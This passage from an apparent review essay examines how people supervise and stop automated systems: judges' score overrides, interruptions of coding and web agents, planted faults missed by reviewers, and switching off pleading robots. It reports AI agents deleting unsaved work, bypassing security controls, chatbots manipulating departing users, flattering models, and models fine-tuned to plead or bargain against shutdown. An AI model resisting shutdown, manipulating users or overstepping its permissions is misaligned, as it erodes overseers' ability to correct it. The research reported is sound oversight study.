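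Even that half is doubtful as a measure of crime, because police may also arrest people partly because of their looks. Outcomes are again missing for detained defendants. To close the gap, the relationship between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among detained defendants as among released ones, which Ludwig and Mullainathan consider implausible. They tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

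They also ran an experiment in which ordinary participants made bail decisions using a criminal record and a randomly altered photograph. Participants responded to the hazard by detaining people with worse records more often, but they also responded to an irrelevant cue, detaining people more often when the photograph made them look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The participants were not judges, and the court data cover detention in general rather than overrides of a score. Appearance can hardly explain the overrides that Angelova and colleagues studied, because those judges usually decided from a written report before seeing the defendant.

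### Aims that the score leaves out

An override that looks like a bad prediction may be sensible if the judge or caseworker has a goal other than predicting risk. A judge might accept a slightly higher risk of a missed court date so that a parent can stay with a child, and a caseworker might leave a high-scoring family alone because a social worker is already visiting.

In the bail study, the researchers found little support for this objection where they could test it. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. To allow for judges caring more about some kinds of misconduct than others, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. At least 74% of judges did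 worse than the algorithm in every subgroup by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The researchers had no comparable test of whether judges wanted to avoid blame or protect someone's job.

The algorithm's recommendations may also strike a questionable balance between harms. In a randomised evaluation of a different pretrial score, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a new crime did enough harm. Angelova and colleagues' comparison largely avoids this problem because it applies the algorithm's ranking of defendants at each judge's own release rate instead of using the algorithm's recommended cutoff.

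The objection has more force in child protection. The scores predict events such as placement in foster care, not whether an investigation would help. Workers may also care about fairness. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the Allegheny tool on its own would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did. So when a worker overrides a correctly calculated score, we can't tell from the score alone whether this was a false stop. But these other aims apply to all families, whether or not their scores were calculated correctly, so they don't by themselves explain why workers departed more often from miscalculated scores.

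*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured harm to children directly instead of agreement with a risk score. The trial covered 4,681 reports to a child-protection agency, whose teams could consult the score for a randomly selected group of families. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

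The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that, because the score summarised a family's history, they could concentrate on what it left out, such as recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate relies on simulation, because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself.

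## Interrupting coding and web agents

Someone supervising an AI agent may face dozens of decisions in an hour, while a judge who overrides a risk score makes only one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A web agent clicks and types on websites, for example to find a flight or fill in a form.

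Users can stop an agent before, during or after an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can also interrupt the agent or undo its changes. An interruption helps only if the user notices the problem in time, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Some users turn on automatic approval and rely on interrupting the agent and reviewing its work.

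### Why people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic took a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and had Claude work out the reason for each from the surrounding session, then group similar reasons together. It lists five common ones:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
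| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

None of the five listed reasons is danger, but they cover only 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic says the list is not exhaustive. A user who stops the agent just before it deletes the wrong folder might also count as supplying a correction.

Danger would probably be missing from such a list even if users were very good at spotting it. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Suppose that one turn in 1,000 (an invented figure) includes a dangerous action. If users interrupt 9% of turns, including every dangerous one, only about 1% of their interruptions are of dangerous turns. Users who never noticed danger would produce nearly the same list.

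To tell the two kinds of user apart, we would need to know how often people interrupt dangerous turns compared with harmless ones. Anthropic had Claude rate risk from 1 to 10, but in a different dataset, which covered nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Nobody has combined the risk ratings with the data on interruptions. Claude also classified the data in both datasets, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking its classifications against the underlying conversations, although they validated the method on internal data where they could.

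In the second dataset, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The drop doesn't show that people supervise dangerous work less, since a complex task like writing a compiler can be mostly harmless and a one-line command can delete a database.

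Supervision also changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

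That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. In signal detection terms, the rise could come from a lower threshold for stopping, better detection of problems, or more problems to detect. The two trends are also separate averages, so the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt often.

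By contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this if people step in when the agent is failing. But we can learn little from it about how people respond to danger, since most programming failures are harmless.

### How much harm the stops prevent

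For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 coding sessions that programmers had made public and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which the user corrected the agent or pushed back. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the user wanted.

According to the model's ratings, users lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of the episodes. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the programmer had not yet saved to that history.

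These figures measure the damage that remained after the user stepped in. If a programmer stops a deletion in time, the episode counts as one that wasted only effort. Tang and colleagues similarly note that developers absorb the burden of failures before they spread. The figures therefore can't show how much harm there would have been without the stops. The sessions also reveal only the failures that users objected to. Severity was the hardest thing for the model to judge, and its severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64 of 100 sampled episodes.

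Developers themselves do mention danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and let them choose several reasons for intervening:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or took a wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
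| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

This is compatible with Anthropic's list, because the survey counts people and Anthropic counts interruptions. A developer who redirects the agent ten times a day and stops a risky command once a month would choose both reasons in the survey, but stopping risky commands would make up a tiny fraction of that developer's interruptions.

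### Approving without looking

People get so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". This weakens what should be the best defence against dangerous commands, since the requests arrive before the commands run. Users can avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, or by switching off permission checks, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

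The trader at Citigroup who dismissed 711 warnings had the same problem. A request that appears before every command, nearly all of them harmless, is easy to see but is almost no help in judging whether a particular command is dangerous, so the user has to read the command to find out.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so developers may be somewhat more careful with secrets. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to approve some kind of action this way (61%, compared with 67% of the others).

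Among developers who knew of security incidents involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of no incident or worrying practice. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. If vivid examples made people stop agents more readily, the developers who knew of incidents should have been more careful than the others. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

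Hearing about incidents probably didn't make people careless. People who approve carelessly may run into more incidents, or some respondents may simply tick more boxes than others. Only 46 respondents knew of no incidents. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that alarming stories make developers slow down before approving an action. Developers who habitually inspected the "diff", a line-by-line list of what the agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands carelessly.

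### Code that fails and code that looks fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in an agent's code to count how many of them people missed. Each of the 36 participants had at least basic knowledge of Python and completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, contained a silent fault in another, and contained a visible fault in the third, in an order that varied between participants. Two results were missing, which left 214 usable tasks.

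In one task, the agent had to write a function that adds up a gym member's approved charges and subtracts refunds. The silently flawed version ignored refunds but passed the task's automatic checks, which didn't test for this. A participant could find the fault by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero. The visibly flawed version returned nothing and failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

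The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants nevertheless fixed the silent fault in just 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did with a silent fault | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
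| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes one fault in each round that a participant fixed without going through all the earlier steps.)

Few participants accepted the code without checking it. Most failures came from checks that could not have revealed the fault, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on their screens and misread it.

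Between rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. They didn't check more often after that, but they recognised significantly more of the faults. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, suspected "a trap in the questions" after learning that one had failed. Practice may have helped too. Few people at work find out so quickly what they have missed.

Participants' confidence didn't show whether they had fixed a fault. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent fault. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the fault and 4.12 when they didn't. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the faults they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairs.

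Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible faults, which would make the contrast with silent faults very large, but they report no success rate for visible faults. The comparison is also unfair because participants could not hand in a task until it passed the checks. Anyone who wanted to continue had to deal with a visible fault, even if a failed check would not normally have made them stop.

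The visible faults were also cruder. A function that returns nothing is easier to recognise as broken than one that mishandles refunds, even without a failed check. A cleaner test would use the same fault in both conditions and change only whether a warning appears. In real work the silent fault may well be more dangerous, since a failed check can keep bad code from reaching customers.

We also can't measure sensitivity from this experiment, because the researchers report how often people missed silent faults but not how often they objected to correct code. Some participants who caught more faults may have been suspicious of everything.

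### How long an alarm lasts

A visible failure might make people more careful in the next task. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between.

If this difference is real, people's alertness depended on how recently they had seen something go wrong, and a single success was enough to end it even though the danger remained. Each round had one task of each kind, so a participant who had seen a visible fault and then a correct solution was certain to get a silent fault next. The researchers had given participants no hint of this pattern.

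The evidence is thin, however, because the 11 cases come from six people and the tasks varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the silent faults in the billing task but only 8% in a task about overlapping class times. The difference remained significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

Seeing a visible failure also didn't help participants overall. They fixed 39% of silent faults that came before the visible one in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. (The 12 and 1 successes above come to 37% of 35 tasks, so the researchers' two counts seem to differ by one.) This comparison is also hard to interpret, because each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. By the second round everyone had seen a visible failure, including those in the "before" group.

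### Stopping a web agent when it does something odd

Users have fewer ways to test a web agent's work than a coding agent's. A programmer can run the code again with different numbers, but someone watching an agent shop online mostly has to judge it by what it clicks.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or take over from at any time. People stepped in when the agent chose the wrong item, repeated itself, ignored a price limit or struggled with a difficult page. Some also stopped it in advance to prevent mistakes, especially irreversible ones, and did so particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. An earlier failure is a vivid memory, but here it was probably also informative, because an agent that has failed on a page is likely to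 fail there again.

People supervised the agent differently even on the half of the tasks that everyone shared. The researchers sorted users into four groups: those who rarely intervened, those who stepped in often, those who made brief corrections and returned control to the agent, and those who took over late and finished the task themselves. Wu and colleagues similarly found that differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much freedom programmers gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as documentation and security work, accounted for only 2%.

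If people supervised mainly according to the hazard, the type of activity should probably matter more than it does. But the hazard also depends on the system a developer is working on, and a security change to a hobby project may be less risky than a change to a medical device's documentation.

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated web agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. Because these models learn from when people actually intervene, they are unlikely to predict an intervention for a kind of danger that users overlook, even when one is needed.

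People who watch an agent closely may stop it for almost any surprise. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent. They could pause the recording, let it continue or skip the rest of the task.

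Supervisors typically stepped in at the first unexpected behaviour, for instance when Operator did not scroll through the terms and conditions. Otherwise they tended to accept what it did. Here is how often people avoided some of the dark patterns:

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
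| An extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors did better on ten of the 16 patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. The researchers write that people were less likely to fall for 14 of the 16, which is true only if the ties count as improvements. Yet supervisors noticed fewer of the manipulations, reporting nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator picked, not at the rest of the page.

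People often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they had stopped the agent over something else. Odd behaviour was a useful cue in this study, but every website contained a dark pattern, and abandoning the task counted as avoiding it. A participant who skipped all eight recordings would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show how often participants would stop an agent needlessly on an honest website, where an agent that ignores the terms and conditions looks just as odd.

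Operator also contributed to this result. The researchers chose it because it had done best of six agents in an earlier test, partly by asking for confirmation before certain sensitive steps. Participants almost always examined what it was doing when it asked.

### Novices, experts and a robot that stops moving

Experience might teach people which surprises matter. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some experience and 5 experts as they supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same recordings of four missions and could intervene once per mission by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

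Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot standing still or coming close to a wall. Experts waited longer because they knew the robot often freed itself. One participant with intermediate experience described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck, since it sometimes recovered in that time.

The researchers then ran the simulation forward with and without each intervention, much as Google replayed its drivers' takeovers. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from experts or intermediates than it did alone, but no more after help from novices. Novices were about as confident as experts, averaging 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while intermediates averaged 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question.

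The novices reacted early but also chose worse destinations, so their timing may not be what made their help ineffective. In one mission, the robot was sent into the narrow tunnel where it was going to get stuck. The simulation combines the effects of when people intervened and what they told the robot to do. People could also intervene only once, which gave them a reason to wait that most supervisors don't have. The statistical tests treat the 108 missions as independent although 27 people supervised them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

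In three missions, the robot got visibly stuck. In the fourth, it had no serious trouble until a junction late in the mission, where it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. On average, the robot did better in that mission without human help. People had intervened before the one moment when it needed help, and they saw little sign of a problem while it drove steadily in the wrong direction.

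Robot experts waited longer to intervene, while Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more often. These findings are compatible because the robot study measured when people used their single intervention, not how often they would intervene if they could do so repeatedly. Anthropic also measured experience by the number of sessions, which is different from skill at judging the work. In the experiment with planted faults, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it makes sense that knowing Python helps people spot a fault in Python code more than knowing the agent does.

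### The failures that people find hard to notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks, and sorted 6,623 failures into 23 types. The most common, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. This matches the second most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, and it resembles the stalled robot that prompted novices to step in. A stuck agent wastes time and money, so stopping it is usually sensible, but the harm is modest.

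The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only half described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. How often people mentioned a type was unrelated to how many recognised it from their own experience when they read an example. For instance, 13 of 16 people recognised an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but nobody had brought it up. So how easily a failure came to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman call availability, was a poor guide to how common it was.

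Each participant then read descriptions of five types of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to expect the failures they rated more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious. If the ratings are right, a user who waits for something to look wrong will mostly stop the less serious failures.

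But these are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured the damage. A failure may seem more serious because it is hard to notice. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't. This could mean that experience is reassuring, that the fears were exaggerated, or that people only know about the failures they noticed. Only 5 of 17 participants said that an agent had ever bypassed a security control while working for them, and the other 12 might not have known if one had.

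## Switching off robots and chatbots that people feel for

Feelings can also make people slower to stop a system, or unwilling to stop it, if it seems friendly or afraid. Researchers have studied this by asking people to switch off a robot that pleads to stay on. A similar case occurred outside the laboratory in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a chatbot model that many users had grown fond of.

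### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-guessing game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot played as their partner and suggested colours. Its suggestions were clever for some participants and poor for others. The researchers also varied how agreeable the robot was, having it either ask politely whether it could make a suggestion or insist that it was its turn.

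Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the instruction came over a walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to beg. Its speech slowed as participants turned the dial that switched it off.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The researchers measured their hesitation from the instruction until the dial reached "off":

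| Average hesitation | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Intelligence and agreeableness both had statistically significant effects, though the effect of intelligence was only just significant. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and times in the slowest group varied so much that one or two very hesitant people could have raised the average considerably. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. A clever partner is also more useful, so people may have hesitated longer partly because erasing it was a real loss.

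Every participant in that experiment heard the robot beg, so the experiment couldn't show what difference the begging made. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* with 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about itself, claiming for example to have eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it noted each answer and moved on. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room.

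At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and said it was scared that it would stay dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on (30%), compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. The style of the earlier conversation did not significantly affect this choice.

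People who did switch the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't, not counting the objection itself. They took 14.4 seconds when a functional robot objected and 6.2 seconds when a sociable one did, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot's objection to cause the longest delay. They suggest that people were puzzled by a sudden outburst from a robot that had only talked about the task. The delay may therefore reflect surprise as much as sympathy. People liked the sociable robot more and felt more stress after switching it off, but liking it did not make them hesitate longer.

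The 14 people who left the robot on could each give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection.

Horstmann's participants had permission to leave the robot on. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 students before the task to switch Nao off when they had finished. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five of them (33%) didn't switch it off at first. That count includes students who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do, so not all 35 were defying the instruction. All 35 switched the robot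 off after the experimenter assured them that it would not be harmed.

Being in charge of the robot did not clearly make people less likely to hold back from switching it off after its plea. Ten of the 35 students who had supervised Nao during the task held back, compared with 13 of the 38 who had worked with it as equals. But the supervisors who did switch it off decided faster. Students who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to hold back. The study had no group without a plea, so it can't show how many students would have held back without one.

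A firm human instruction seems to overcome most of this reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks when it made mistakes. All participants went up to the maximum shock, although they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In another experiment, everyone who was told to smash a small robot with a hammer did so.

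### What a harmless robot can't show

These experiments test salience more cleanly than the records of test drivers or judges, because Nao and the iCat were harmless in every condition, whether or not they stayed on. Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a robot that objected to being switched off. The share of people who left the robot on rose from 2% without the objection to 30% with it, an increase that greater safety could not explain.

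But the robots were harmless, so nobody who left one on made a missed stop. The experiments vary only the cue, which is half of the two-way test. People who spare a harmless toy might still switch off an industrial robot that is about to hit somebody. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the plea and the danger.

In the earlier worked example, the ideal supervisor catches 58 of 100 dangers. If a plea made a needless stop seem twice as bad, the supervisor would demand more evidence before stopping and would catch 44, or only 17 if the plea made it seem ten times as bad. Nobody has measured how much a plea affects such decisions. Fondness for the system could add to the effect by making the system seem safer, as the affect heuristic predicts.

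Only one of the experiments gave people a practical reason to switch the robot off. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching them, then asked them to switch it off to "prevent overheating". For half of the students, all the motors stopped at once and the arm collapsed, as robots usually do. Seventeen of these 20 described this with words such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before the motors stopped, and only 3 of 20 described the movement negatively. Most said the robot had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

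Oberlender and Erel measured how people reacted to a robot being switched off, but not whether they refused or delayed. Their results suggest designers can make switching off a robot less upsetting without changing what the switch does. But students also rated the robot that folded itself up as more likeable, intelligent and lifelike. If Bartneck's findings apply, the students might take longer to switch it off next time.

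### Chatbots that plead

Some companion chatbots plead with users who try to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research which found that apps from five of six companies responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as saying that they needed the user. All six kinds of tactic kept people talking longer than an ordinary reply did, although some of the more aggressive ones made people feel angry, guilty or creeped out. These users were only ending a conversation, not switching off the chatbot.

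*Moral Concern for AI* comes closer to testing whether people will switch off a language model that pleads. In a three-round game, 498 Americans could harm GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a small bonus. The model vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. Participants were generally sceptical that AI systems can suffer, but they gave up some money to spare the model, harming it in only 1.4 of the three rounds on average. The game did not test whether they would also put another person at risk to spare it.

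A language model's pleas can also change with its training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test of whether a model resists being shut down after fine-tuning, which is additional training. A response counts as resistance if the model pleads, bargains, plays on the user's guilt or asks the user to campaign on its behalf. If training can change how likely a model is to do these things, how strongly it pleads is poor evidence of whether stopping it is a mistake.

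### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. In the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Thousands of users protested within hours of OpenAI withdrawing GPT-4o, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move creative and other work to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

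OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Business customers could use it in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI said newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share was higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

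None of these reasons for the withdrawal, return or retirement involves danger. OpenAI presented the August change as an upgrade, so the protests reversed a product decision rather than a safety stop.

People had nevertheless raised safety concerns about GPT-4o. Wu reports that OpenAI undid an update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering and agreeable, and that the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. The family of a 23-year-old man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT goaded him into suicide, but Built In does not say which model he was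 using. These concerns suggest a hazard, but they don't show how large it was or how much harm GPT-4o did in the six months after its return.

Many users objected to losing a product they relied on. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes comments from a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version sometimes contradicted itself. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post in public may exaggerate their grief.

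Lai found that resentment at losing the choice was different from attachment. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but they weren't significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. OpenAI might therefore have avoided some of the anger by giving notice and keeping GPT-4o available for a while.

Protests against withdrawing a model are hard to interpret when the alleged hazard is emotional reliance, because the users most at risk may also be the most determined to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. But people would also protest if a model had really helped them, so we can't tell from the strength of the protest whether GPT-4o should have been kept.

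### When reluctance may be right

Reluctance to switch off an AI system may also be a moral response. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a problem sooner than people expected. The Prindle Institute (2025) describes a modern argument that people should avoid being cruel to chatbots because there is at least a chance of harming them. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) stresses how uncertain it is whether language models have any welfare, and what moral claims they would have if they did.

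If an AI system has interests, the harm done by stopping it counts against every stop, even a necessary one. In the robot experiments, leaving the robot on had no downside, so even a slight chance that it could suffer was a reason to leave it on. Participants did not know that the researchers had scripted its fear. Leaving it on was therefore not necessarily a mistake, even if the robot felt nothing.

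However, a moral response should depend on evidence that the system has interests. Some of the reluctance to switch systems off seems to involve beliefs about whether they do. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which people who thought of the mind as separate from the body were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. But Oberlender and Erel's students thought of death or sleep depending on how the same robot arm moved, and its movement was not evidence of whether it could suffer.

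A plea is also weak evidence of feelings if the system's makers wrote it or trained the system to produce it. In 1960, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking whether it had feelings. Scripted pleas like Nao's don't meet his condition that the robot be taught not to lie.

Whether a shutdown is permanent also matters. Bartneck's participants believed they were erasing the iCat's personality forever, whereas Nao could be switched on again. After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept an older version available to software developers. If AI systems have interests, pausing a system probably harms it less than erasing it, so a supervisor who takes a system's plea seriously can still stop it when it is dangerous.

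## Withdrawing a whole system: robotaxi fleets and a hospital alert

A regulator that suspends a company's permit, or a hospital that switches off a warning system, stops every copy at once, sometimes for good, while a test driver who takes the wheel stops one car briefly. Regulators and hospitals usually have days or weeks to decide, which leaves time to measure the hazard. But the people deciding rarely watch the system themselves, so they depend on news reports, complaints and what the operator tells them.

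### The Cruise suspension

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

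Even an excellent driver might have hit someone thrown into the lane, but the car's second movement came from a software fault that all 950 of Cruise's driverless systems shared. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its order cites the dragging, which it says increased the risk of further injury and suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It also cites Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. According to the order, Cruise met officials on 3 October and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, without mentioning that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and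 received the full footage on 13 October. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also cites two rules on unreasonable risk to the public, which applied to Cruise's separate testing permit.

Cruise (2024) published a review of these events by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors. The lawyers concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video on 3 October, but that a poor internet connection may have frozen or blanked out the dragging. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. Staff had planned to show the video without comment and wait for questions. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive anyone, but they interviewed only people who worked for the company.

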